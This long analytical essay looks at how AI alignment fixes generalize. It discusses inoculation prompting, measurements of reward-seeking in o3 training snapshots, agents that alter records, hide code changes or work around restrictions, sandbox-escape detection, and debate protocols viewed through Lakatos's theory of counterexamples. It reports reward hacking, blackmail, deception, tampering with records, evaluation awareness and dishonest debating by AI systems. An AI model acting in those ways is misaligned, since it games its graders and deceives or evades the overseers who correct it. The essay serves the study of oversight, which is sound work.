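Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call inoculation prompting a partial remedy in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and cite later evidence that it can still lead to undesirable generalization. According to the subtitle of *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment "behind contextual triggers". A model might behave well in ordinary tests but misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its training. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could overestimate how well the remedy worked.

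The Anthropic experiment shows that hacking can lead to other misconduct and that a single line can prevent much of it. It can't show how often hacking has this effect in normal training, because the researchers taught the model the hacks and chose tasks where the hacks would work.

### When a fix spreads

Inoculation prompting is evidence against the view that each patch blocks only one bad behavior. The line added to the prompt mentioned only reward hacking, but it reduced sabotage and deception. The blackmail fix that Leike reported is also evidence against this view.

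Reinforcement learning can also spread good behavior. In one experiment, researchers trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They then tested the models on more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and good behavior. On over 80% of them, the models did better than models that had received the same amount of computing power but not this training.

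A little training had a large effect here, while thousands of practice games didn't teach KataGo to protect its rings. One possible reason is that language models already have the relevant concepts. They were trained on a great deal of text about cheating, lying and following rules, so a few examples may be enough to show which of these the developers care about. KataGo learned from Go positions alone, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that leading Go programs fail to represent ring shapes in a way that amateurs easily learn. Similarly, Armstrong's cleaning robot could generalize from white vases to all vases only if it had some concept of a vase.

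If this explanation is right, patches should generalize well for failures people have often written about, and less well for strange ones. The camera story in the first section depends on the AI knowing things that people have no words for, so success in patching blackmail is weak evidence that patches would work there. The reward button problem also remains, because "be honest" and "do what the grader checks for" can lead to the same answer in every training example.

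### A general habit of seeking reward

Højmark and colleagues, who work at the evaluation group Apollo Research and at OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it forms beliefs about its grader and acts on them. A model can hack without being a reward-seeker if it has learned a trick that happens to score well, and a reward-seeker may not hack if its graders reward honest work. Developers can remove hacks one by one if they are separate tricks, but if the hacks come from a single habit of reward-seeking, removing one may only teach the model what that grader checks.

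The usual way to break a false pattern is to add training examples that don't fit it. For example, an AI playing a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin, but learned to run to the right instead. Its designers could have put coins elsewhere, so that running right no longer led to the reward. This doesn't work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what will be rewarded gets the highest score on every new example, and training doesn't penalize it.

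A reward-seeker is therefore hard to detect by watching it under a good grader. Asking a model to choose between its grader and its users doesn't help much either, because a capable model may recognize the question as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. They then put both copies in a situation where the model has promised to be honest but can finish the task only by breaking its promise. The more the copies' behavior differs, the more it depends on what they believe the grader rewards.

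They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot could be honest, but its honesty depended on what it predicted the grader would reward. The trend also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use double quotes in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots followed the grader's supposed preferences more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the grader, the results changed much less over the run.

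A second result links the habit to hacking. The researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had deliberately trained to hack. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Training on particular hacks had apparently strengthened a more general tendency.

This doesn't show that all reinforcement learning has the same effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. The o3 snapshots also lacked the safety training that a company would normally add before release. Safety training might reduce reward-seeking, or it might teach the model that graders like to see honesty. Højmark and colleagues cite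 some early evidence for the second possibility from another experiment, in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

Goals other than reward might also produce such a habit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, and that several related goals are plausible for the same reasons. A patch aimed at thoughts about reward could miss the related goals.

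### How training spreads a habit

Some researchers have started to predict which behaviors training will strengthen. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each task and training favors the better ones. After each batch of attempts, the weight that the model gives to a behavior changes, on a logarithmic scale, by

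Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behavior, Ā is how far above or below average those attempts score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training setup. A related equation for reward, with the constant fitted to a single run, predicted the gains across 318 runs fairly well (correlation 0.79).

Suppose κη is 1 and developers penalize two similar hacks equally, so that Ā is −1 for both. The first hack appears in 20% of attempts and loses 0.2 per batch. The second appears in 0.01% of attempts and loses 0.0001, or 2,000 times less, and a hack that never appears loses nothing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment on small language models with the same result. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, but a trait that no attempt displayed didn't change,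 however strongly it was linked to reward.

This is one way a patch can leave similar hacks untouched. The penalty acts on what the model does in training, and a close variant may not appear until the first hack stops earning reward. The formula also allows for training against one hack to weaken others. If the model has learned to cheat in general, π should count every kind of cheating, and the penalty applies to them all. The formula doesn't show which description fits a given model.

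The same arithmetic explains why a general habit might grow faster than separate tricks. Suppose there are 100 kinds of coding task, each with a trick that works only on that kind. A model uses each trick in 1% of its attempts at the right kind of task, which is 0.01% of all attempts. It also reasons about what the grader will reward in 1% of attempts at every kind of task. If the habit and the tricks all earn the same advantage, the habit grows 100 times as fast as any single trick.

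Varied training therefore favors the general habit, at least in theory. *Physics of RL* concludes from a toy mathematical model that, with enough variety in training, reasoning about reward eventually dominates even if it is very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a larger collaboration led by Teun van der Weij, works out the training pressures more formally. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

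Adding more varied examples helps only if the strategy that works on all of them is the intended one. Tseng and colleagues recommend a larger variety of attacks for Go, where this condition holds because a program that protects all its rings will beat every ring attack. More varied safety training also helped in the Anthropic study. But a coding model may be able to succeed on every example either by doing honest work or by pleasing the grader, and variety alone won't determine which it learns. Developers would also need examples where the grader rewards the right answer but a reward-seeking model would expect it to reward a different one.

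### Fixes in models that people use

In laboratory experiments, researchers can compare a model with and without a patch. A patch's effect is harder to isolate in models in everyday use, because developers change many things at once. After Anthropic made progress on its original blackmail tests, researchers on its Alignment Science Blog described four further kinds of misconduct in agents: altering records, hiding a code change, mislabeling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on the agent's behalf. Anthropic presents these as concrete cases that developers can now measure and guard against. They may be failures that the blackmail fix didn't affect, rather than new ones that replaced blackmail. To find out, researchers would have to run the new tests on models from before and after the fix.

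A rate of zero after a patch might mean that the model has lost the tendency, or that it has learned to recognize the test. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. This problem affects Leike's blackmail result more than the Go results, since KataGo has no awareness of being tested.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, all with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases have no comparison group, so they can't show whether an earlier patch had made the behavior more or less likely. They do show that a current model sometimes treats a restriction as an obstacle, as Yudkowsky's argument assumes.

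Developers can also use safeguards other than training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a classifier that watches for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a shield in Malomgré and Simoens's sense, so it depends on whether the classifier recognizes the next attempt, not on how well the model generalizes from past corrections. A classifier trained on known attempts could have the same trouble with new ones that KataGo had with rings.

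## Ways to answer a counterexample, with AI debate as the case

KataGo's developer responded to a failure by changing the program's training, and Anthropic responded to one by changing a prompt. People can also change what they claim about a system. The philosopher Imre Lakatos listed the options after studying how nineteenth-century mathematicians dealt with exceptions to a theorem about solid shapes. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) retells their arguments as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes.

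The theorem concerns polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. A cube has 8 vertices (corners), 12 edges and 6 faces, and

V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2

For a pyramid with a triangular base, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is also 2 (4 − 6 + 4). Leonhard Euler conjectured in the 1750s that this is true of every polyhedron.

Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1811. It can be pictured with a hollow solid made of thin rubber. Cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat leaves a network whose total should be 1, because one face is gone. Drawing diagonals until every face is a triangle doesn't change the total, because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. The next step is to remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 +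 1 = 1, so the original solid must have given 2.

One pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube removes a face but no edge. This step of the proof is therefore false as stated, although the formula is still true of the cube. Lakatos calls such a case a local counterexample because it refutes a lemma (a step that the proof relies on) but not the conclusion. The teacher repairs the step by removing only triangles on the boundary, and has to repair it again when a pupil finds an order of removal that splits the network in two.

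A global counterexample refutes the conclusion itself. A cube with a cubic hollow inside has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. For a picture frame with mitered corners, it is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Both are also local counterexamples, since neither will stretch flat once a face is removed.

A global counterexample is a case in which an AI behaves badly under an alignment scheme. A local counterexample shows only that a reason for trusting the scheme was wrong, and the AI may still behave well. A researcher who confuses the two may abandon a sound scheme because of a bad argument for it.

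### Five responses

The table applies each response on Lakatos's list to the two solids and to Christiano's warehouse AI, which replaces the delivery records it learns from.

| Response | Hollow cube | Picture frame | Warehouse AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Drop the formula | Drop the formula | Stop training AIs on measured results |
| Monster-barring | Say it isn't a polyhedron, because its surface is in two parts | Say it isn't a polyhedron, because every plane through the opening cuts it in two places | Call the tampering a security breach, so that it doesn't count as misalignment |
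| Exception-barring | Claim the formula only for solids without cavities | Claim it only for solids without tunnels | Don't use the scheme in warehouses like this one |
| Monster-adjustment | Count it as two cubes, each of which gives 2 | Count it as four bars, each of which gives 2 | Conclude that the AI was correcting errors in the records |
| Lemma-incorporation | Require that the solid will stretch flat after losing a face | Require the same thing | Require that the AI can't influence the records, and check every way it might |

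Surrender means abandoning the formula and trying something radically new, as one pupil wants to do. Anyone who does this discards a result that holds for a great many solids, without finding out which step of the proof was at fault.

In monster-barring, people redefine their terms so that the awkward case no longer counts. Lakatos's monster-barrer produces a new definition after every counterexample, until another pupil asks why he doesn't just define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. The definition in the table that excludes the picture frame comes from a French mathematician writing in 1890, and Lakatos points out that it also excludes some harmless solids with dents. Redefinition can clarify what people meant, but it doesn't stop the warehouse AI from replacing records.

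Exception-barring is more honest, because people admit that the counterexample is real and restrict the claim. But it is hard to know whether the list of exceptions is complete. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) discusses a version of the theorem for polyhedra with no cavities, tunnels or "multiple structures". A cube with a smaller cube stuck to the middle of one face has none of these, yet it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Henri Poincaré, quoted in *Mathematical Monsters* (Aberdein, 2019), compared this kind of move to fencing in a herd against wolves without checking whether some wolves were already inside. People can also restrict the claim to clearly safe cases, such as solids with no dents or holes, but this excludes many solids that satisfy the formula.

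A monster-adjuster keeps the claim and reinterprets the case. Lakatos's example is a star-shaped solid that Johannes Kepler called the urchin. If its faces are 12 five-pointed stars, then vertices minus edges plus faces is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. If they are 60 triangles, it is 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Aberdein allows that reinterpretation may be the best remedy when somebody has misread the case, but otherwise it postpones the discovery of a real problem. The warehouse AI might have been correcting errors, but its developers would need some evidence of that beyond their wish to keep the scheme.

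Lemma-incorporation means finding the step of the proof that fails and making it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube and the frame both fail at the stretching step, so one condition excludes both. The cube with a smaller cube attached fails at the next step, because a line from the outer edge of its ring-shaped face to the inner edge doesn't divide that face in two. The theorem in the book version of *Proofs and Refutations* is therefore limited to polyhedra that can be stretched flat and have no ring-shaped faces.

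Of the five, this response teaches the most. By asking why the frame won't stretch flat, mathematicians arrived at a more general formula for solids with a single surface and no ring-shaped faces:

V − E + F = 2 − 2g

Here g is the number of tunnels. The frame has one, so it gives 0. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces that give 2 each. Both former exceptions now follow from a rule. Bağçe and Başkent list a further step in Lakatos's method, which is to check whether other proofs rely on the same lemma. An alignment researcher who traces the warehouse failure to the AI's influence over its own records can look for other schemes that assume the AI has no such influence. Unlike a mathematician, the researcher can also change the system until the assumption holds.

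Even lemma-incorporation can miss an unstated assumption. A cylinder has no vertices, two circular edges and three faces, so V − E + F = 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, but at first no step of the proof seems to fail. The class then notices that removing the curved side leaves two separate discs, and that the proof relied on the network being in one piece. Bağçe and Başkent conclude that lemma-incorporation remains somewhat ad hoc, because in practice people add only the conditions for which they already have counterexamples.

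### The 2018 debate proposal

AI safety via debate, like Euler's formula, is supported by a proof, and researchers have repaired the scheme several times. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AIs argue about an answer, a person judges the argument, and the verdict becomes the training signal for both.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI says that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second objects to one step, a call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can check which version is running without understanding the rest of the program.

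The 2018 proposal included a theorem about how much a judge could supervise through debate. A single AI can convince a judge of some hard answers by supplying a proof that is easy to check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that with two debaters, and a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be far larger than the class of problems whose answers have short proofs.

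Suppose an AI says that it carried out a computation of 1,048,576 steps correctly. It splits this claim into two, one about each half of the computation. If the original claim is false, at least one half contains an error, and an honest opponent picks that half. After 20 rounds of halving, the debaters reach a single step, which the judge can check. If the original claim is true, a dishonest opponent has no error to pick, so in either case the judge gets the right answer by checking only one step.

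This argument works only if the opponent can find the half with the error. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved their theorem for debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find it.

### Debaters who change their meaning

When Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI held debates between people, dishonest debaters found they could escape by using a vague word and deciding later what it had meant. For example, a debater says that a drug works. When the opponent shows that patients don't live longer, the debater says that "works" meant lowering blood pressure. If the opponent had attacked the blood pressure claim, the debater would have given "works" another meaning.

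In early 2020 the researchers described a rule against this, called cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to anything said afterward, so it can't tailor its definitions to the later argument. If its answer conflicts with what the opponent says now, the judge can see the conflict.

In Lakatos's terms, the researchers had found the hidden lemma that each claim keeps one meaning throughout a debate. They incorporated it as a condition and also changed the rules to make it hold. The new rule works for words they never tested, because it doesn't depend on which word is vague.

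### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes described a worse problem later in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. Barnes called this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments had appeared naturally in experiments, so a debater doesn't have to be unusually cunning to produce one.

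In one example, debater A claims that a very large number, x, is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. A splits the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows x isn't prime, so B knows that A is wrong. But to pick a range that contains a factor, B would have to factor x, and there is no known efficient way to do that, so B has to guess. If one in ten parts of the argument is false at each stage, B's guesses will follow the error through six rounds one time in a million. Otherwise the debate ends at a true statement and A wins.

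This is a global counterexample to debate as a way of training real AIs, because the judge accepts a false answer. It isn't a counterexample to the theorem, since a debater with unlimited computing power could factor x. The guilty assumption was already a condition of the theorem, and Barnes showed that debaters with limited computing power don't meet it, even if they are equally capable.

The problem also affects other methods that divide a hard question into easier ones, including iterated amplification. Some researchers could reasonably have given up at this point.

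In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate instead. Debaters have to write out their whole argument in steps that a person could judge, rather than dividing claims step by step. In the programming example, the first AI would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, answering any plausible criticism in advance. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win, and the judge may need to check only one step.

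This is the kind of exception-barring that restricts a claim to safe cases, like limiting Euler's formula to solids with no dents or holes. The researchers chose the restriction well because they knew which step of the earlier argument had failed. But they gave up much of debate's appeal, which was that a few rounds could replace an argument too long for anyone to write out.

### Making the arguer find the mistake

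Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, brings back the step-by-step division and changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error.

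Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from a flaw that neither debater can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can produce good enough probabilities with not much more computing power than Alice if each claim has few subclaims. The size of the strategy they construct for him grows with 8ⁿ, where n is the number of subclaims, because he has to consider every combination of true and false answers. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

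The new rules create a difficulty for an honest Alice. Suppose all ten of her subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Then he rejects her conclusion completely, although he is wrong by only ten points about any particular subclaim. The protocol needs an assumption to deal with this, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong,

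chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

For Alice's ten subclaims, ρ is 10. An argument that most published studies support a drug can be much more stable. If 66 of 99 studies support it, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is about 4.

Only an honest prover needs a stable argument. If Alice, the prover, is dishonest and her argument is unstable, Bob can still win on average, because the protocol treats unstable arguments as failures whether they are true or false. Without the stability assumption, the judge therefore rejects some correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones.

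The first published version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error, and a revision in July 2026 uses the probability that each subclaim is true, without conditioning on the others. The students in Lakatos's classroom follow the same sequence when they state a condition, examine the proof and find that the condition isn't quite the one they need.

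### Incorporated lemma or barred exception?

The stability requirement looks like a case of barring exceptions, because it excludes some honest arguments too. A's argument about the prime number is extremely unstable because one false subclaim ruins the conclusion, but an honest mathematical proof has the same structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the restriction by saying that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. That suspicion is sensible for drug trials or legal evidence, but less so for a proof in which each step is exact.

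The case for calling it an incorporated lemma became much stronger in October 2026. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, showed that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity computer scientists already used. It measures how easily someone could hide a few errors that change a conclusion. They built a simpler protocol around it. Alice gives subclaims and an answer for each. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to those answers, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, so he doesn't have to know which subclaims are false.

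If Alice wrongly says that 66 of 99 studies support her, Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a study she misdescribed. With d levels of subclaims, a debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so the debaters have to repeat the debate roughly ρᵈ times. The next table compares three kinds of argument, each with 99 subclaims per claim and three levels. Checking everything would mean checking 99³ = 970,299 statements.

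| What the conclusion needs | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, and Alice says 66 of 99 are true | about 4 | 64 |
| A majority, and Alice says 50 of 99 are true | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 | 99 | 970,299 |

For the first kind, about 300 debates would expose a false answer 99% of the time, but for the last kind, debate takes at least as much work as checking everything.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can ask questions but can't inspect how the answers are produced. One of Lakatos's pupils asks for conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient, so that no examples remain outside the theorem. Li and colleagues come close to supplying such conditions within their framework. You can use ρ, like the number of tunnels in a solid, to predict what will happen in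 the excluded cases as well as the safe ones.

Stability began as a plausible restriction and has become an incorporated lemma, but it still narrows the scope of the result. In the earlier example of a computation with 1,048,576 steps, each claim splits into two halves that both have to be correct, so ρ is 2 and there are 20 levels (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The opponent in the 2018 theorem could expose an error in one debate, whereas debaters of limited power under the new protocol need about as many debates as there are steps.

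The proof that this can't be improved relies on the black-box assumption, so that is the next assumption to question. Researchers might find a way around the black box, or use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open other ways to relax the assumption.

None of these repairs addresses Christiano's second failure story, in which an AI knows things it can't explain piece by piece. Every protocol that uses step-by-step division requires an honest debater who can break the question into subclaims and answer them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this condition but don't offer a way to meet it.

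### Criticism and tests from 2025 and 2026

Brown-Cohen and Irving announced their protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and Barnes praised the technical work there. But Barnes didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide up questions, and found the paper's title a bit misleading. That seems fair, since the theorem leaves many arguments uncovered.

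*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone who doesn't work on debate, examines one way of making arguments stable in the 2025 version. Alice supports each subclaim with several pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. The evidence must be independent, which the protocol can't check, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues had acknowledged. For example, 66 studies that all use the same faulty data may form a large majority and still be wrong.

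A more serious problem is that the agents trained to play prover-estimator games in Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) didn't settle into the honest play that the theory describes. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others fell into patterns that gave the judge no useful information. These results are like Lakatos's cylinder because the scheme fails without contradicting any step of the proof. The theorem describes how debaters behave at equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing strategy within the rules. Using it to train an AI also assumes that training reaches that equilibrium.

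Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable with their own protocol than with prover-estimator debate, because each player has an honest strategy that works on every question, whatever the other player does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does, possibly in a complicated way, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. An experiment like Guan and Hou's could test whether training is more stable. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* goes further and argues that the theory should be about learning from the start, instead of only about which answers a judge can verify.

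The theory also takes the judge's answers as given, so researchers have to test whether debate helps real judges. Several studies from 2023 and 2024 compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the good results come from tests in which the judge couldn't see the reference material. In those tests, a debater can help by quoting the hidden text. When the judge can read everything and still doesn't understand the subject, a dishonest debater may win by being more convincing.

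Another test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), measured what judges believed before the debate to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. The result in its title is encouraging for debates with human judges, but researchers who use a weak model as a cheap substitute for a person may underestimate how much debate helps.

A debate can also reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol may ensure each statement is accurate without controlling what else the transcript conveys. For example, a debater could truthfully defend a piece of code while choosing examples that make the judge more willing to approve a different change later. Stability doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only whether the verdict is correct.

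## Lakatos's test for a degenerating programme, applied to side-effect penalties

Li and colleagues proved that the stability condition in AI debate marks a real limit, but for more than a year before that it had looked like an arbitrary restriction. Someone who judged the patch when it appeared could easily have dismissed it. Lakatos saw the same difficulty in physics, where scientists sometimes patch a theory for decades and turn out to be right. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), a collection that includes his main paper on the subject from 1970, he proposed judging a whole series of changes together.

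### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos called such a series a research programme. Its theories share a hard core of assumptions, which for Newton's programme were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict where Mars will be tonight, an astronomer also needs the planets' masses and positions and a theory of how the atmosphere bends light, among other assumptions. These make up the protective belt. When a prediction fails, logic implies only that something in the core or the belt is false, and Newtonians agreed to look for the mistake in the belt. Lakatos called this kind of rule a negative heuristic.

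A programme also has a positive heuristic, which is a rough plan for improving the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law ruled that out, so he let both bodies move around their common center of gravity. Then he added more planets, gave them size, let them spin, and let them pull on each other. He knew the early models were false, and he knew roughly how he would replace them. He made most of the changes to solve theoretical problems rather than to fit observations, so he could ignore many counterexamples until he was ready for them.

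A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version keeps what its predecessor got right and predicts some unexpected fact. It is empirically progressive if observation confirms some of these predictions now and then. Otherwise it is degenerating. Lakatos didn't require observation to confirm every new prediction immediately.

He distinguished three ways in which a patch can be ad hoc:

| What is wrong with the patch | Lakatos's example |
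|---|---|
| It predicts nothing new | Monster-barring, which redefines a term to exclude a counterexample |
| It predicts something new, but nothing has confirmed it | The Lorentz–FitzGerald hypothesis that moving objects contract |
| It may predict correctly, but it isn't part of the programme's plan | Max Planck's 1900 formula for radiation, which Planck himself found arbitrary |

The last row makes the test quite strict, because Lakatos counts a programme as degenerating if its successes come from a string of unrelated fixes, even when its predictions come true.

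### Neptune and Vulcan

In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle looked for it from the Berlin Observatory and found Neptune. On September 25, 1846, he wrote to Le Verrier, "The planet whose position you predicted really exists" (quoted in Krajnović, 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*).

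Le Verrier later found a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around it, and astronomers had measured this movement at 565 arcseconds per century. According to the website Fourmilab, Le Verrier could not account for 38.3 of those arcseconds (the modern figure is 43). At that rate, the unexplained movement would take more than three million years to complete a circle, but it was much larger than the measurement error.

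Le Verrier used the same reasoning as before and proposed another unseen planet, as Nautilus' *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* describes. Science News' *Trust in gravity isn’t always the best astronomy policy* adds that he had doubted anyone could have missed such a planet, but changed his mind when an amateur astronomer reported a disk crossing the sun. He named the planet Vulcan and calculated when it would be visible, but it never appeared.

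Before astronomers searched for either planet, Vulcan was as good a patch as Neptune. Both kept Newton's laws, followed the plan of looking for another body when an orbit didn't match predictions, and predicted where that body would be. Vulcan was ad hoc only in the sense that nothing confirmed it, which Le Verrier could not have known in advance. So a researcher can tell immediately whether a patch makes new predictions but, if it does, may have to wait a long time to find out whether they are right.

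The failure to find Vulcan didn't refute Newton either. Lakatos imagines a physicist who explains a planet's departure from its predicted path by an unseen neighbor. When nobody finds the neighbor, he says a cloud of dust hides it. When a satellite sent to find the dust detects none, he says a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Each excuse is testable, and if a test had succeeded, people would have celebrated it as another victory for Newton.

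Astronomers kept Newton's theory until Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. The orbit was already known, so under Lakatos's original definition it did not count as a novel prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that his colleague Elie Zahar amended the definition so that a known fact also counts as novel if the programme was not designed to explain it. Einstein had been working on other problems, so Mercury's orbit counts as novel support for general relativity.

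### What counts as progress in a design

Lakatos's test is meant for theories that describe the world, so it needs some translation to apply to an alignment scheme, which is supposed to work. The nearest thing to a novel prediction is success in a case that nobody had in mind when writing the patch. By Zahar's amendment, fixing an already known failure can also count if the patch was written in response to something else. A patch can earn some credit by exposing an assumption that researchers can test. Just as a new theory has to keep its predecessor's successes, a patched AI has to keep passing the old tests while still doing useful work.

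Many schemes exist only on paper, where there is nothing to observe. Lakatos thought that such a programme was still degenerating if the problems it solved were less interesting than the original one, and especially if it had created those problems itself. He applied this test to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to measure how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap solved one subproblem after another and ended up with technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn.

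Adam Shimi proposed a more lenient standard for alignment in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). He wouldn't bet on any existing proposal, but he thought the field could still make progress if researchers judged proposals by what they could learn from their mistakes. By this standard, even Vulcan was useful, since failing to find it led astronomers to look elsewhere for the cause of Mercury's motion. The standard's weakness is that people can learn something from almost any failure. It works better if they can name the lesson and show that somebody used it.

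### Choosing a baseline

Research on side effects is a good place to apply these ideas, because it went through a well-documented series of patches in a few years. An agent that has to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way if its reward doesn't mention vases. Designers can't list everything it shouldn't break, so they look for a general penalty on changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

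r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s at time t, d measures how far the resulting state deviates from a baseline state s′, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but saving a few steps doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

In Lakatos's terms, the hard core is the idea that one general measure of change can prevent harmful side effects without a list of harms. The baseline and the deviation measure belong to the protective belt. The positive heuristic is to build small environments that each expose one bad incentive, and then find which component causes it.

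A vase sits on a conveyor belt. If nobody touches it, it falls off and breaks at step 3 of a 20-step episode. The agent earns 50 points for lifting it off at step 1. At step 2, the agent can leave the vase safe or put it back on the belt. If the agent puts it back, the vase breaks at step 5. A second belt carries a dish of sushi, which a customer will eat at step 3. There the agent earns 50 points for an unrelated job, and it can take the dish off the belt at step 1.

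Let β be 1, and let d be 1 if the object's condition (intact or broken, uneaten or eaten) differs from the baseline and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's total scores are:

| Baseline | Leaves vase safe | Puts vase back | Lets customer eat | Takes sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 34 | 32 | 50 |
| Inaction | 32 | 48 | 50 | 32 |
| Stepwise inaction, immediate effects only | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
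| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 49 | 48 | 50 | 49 |

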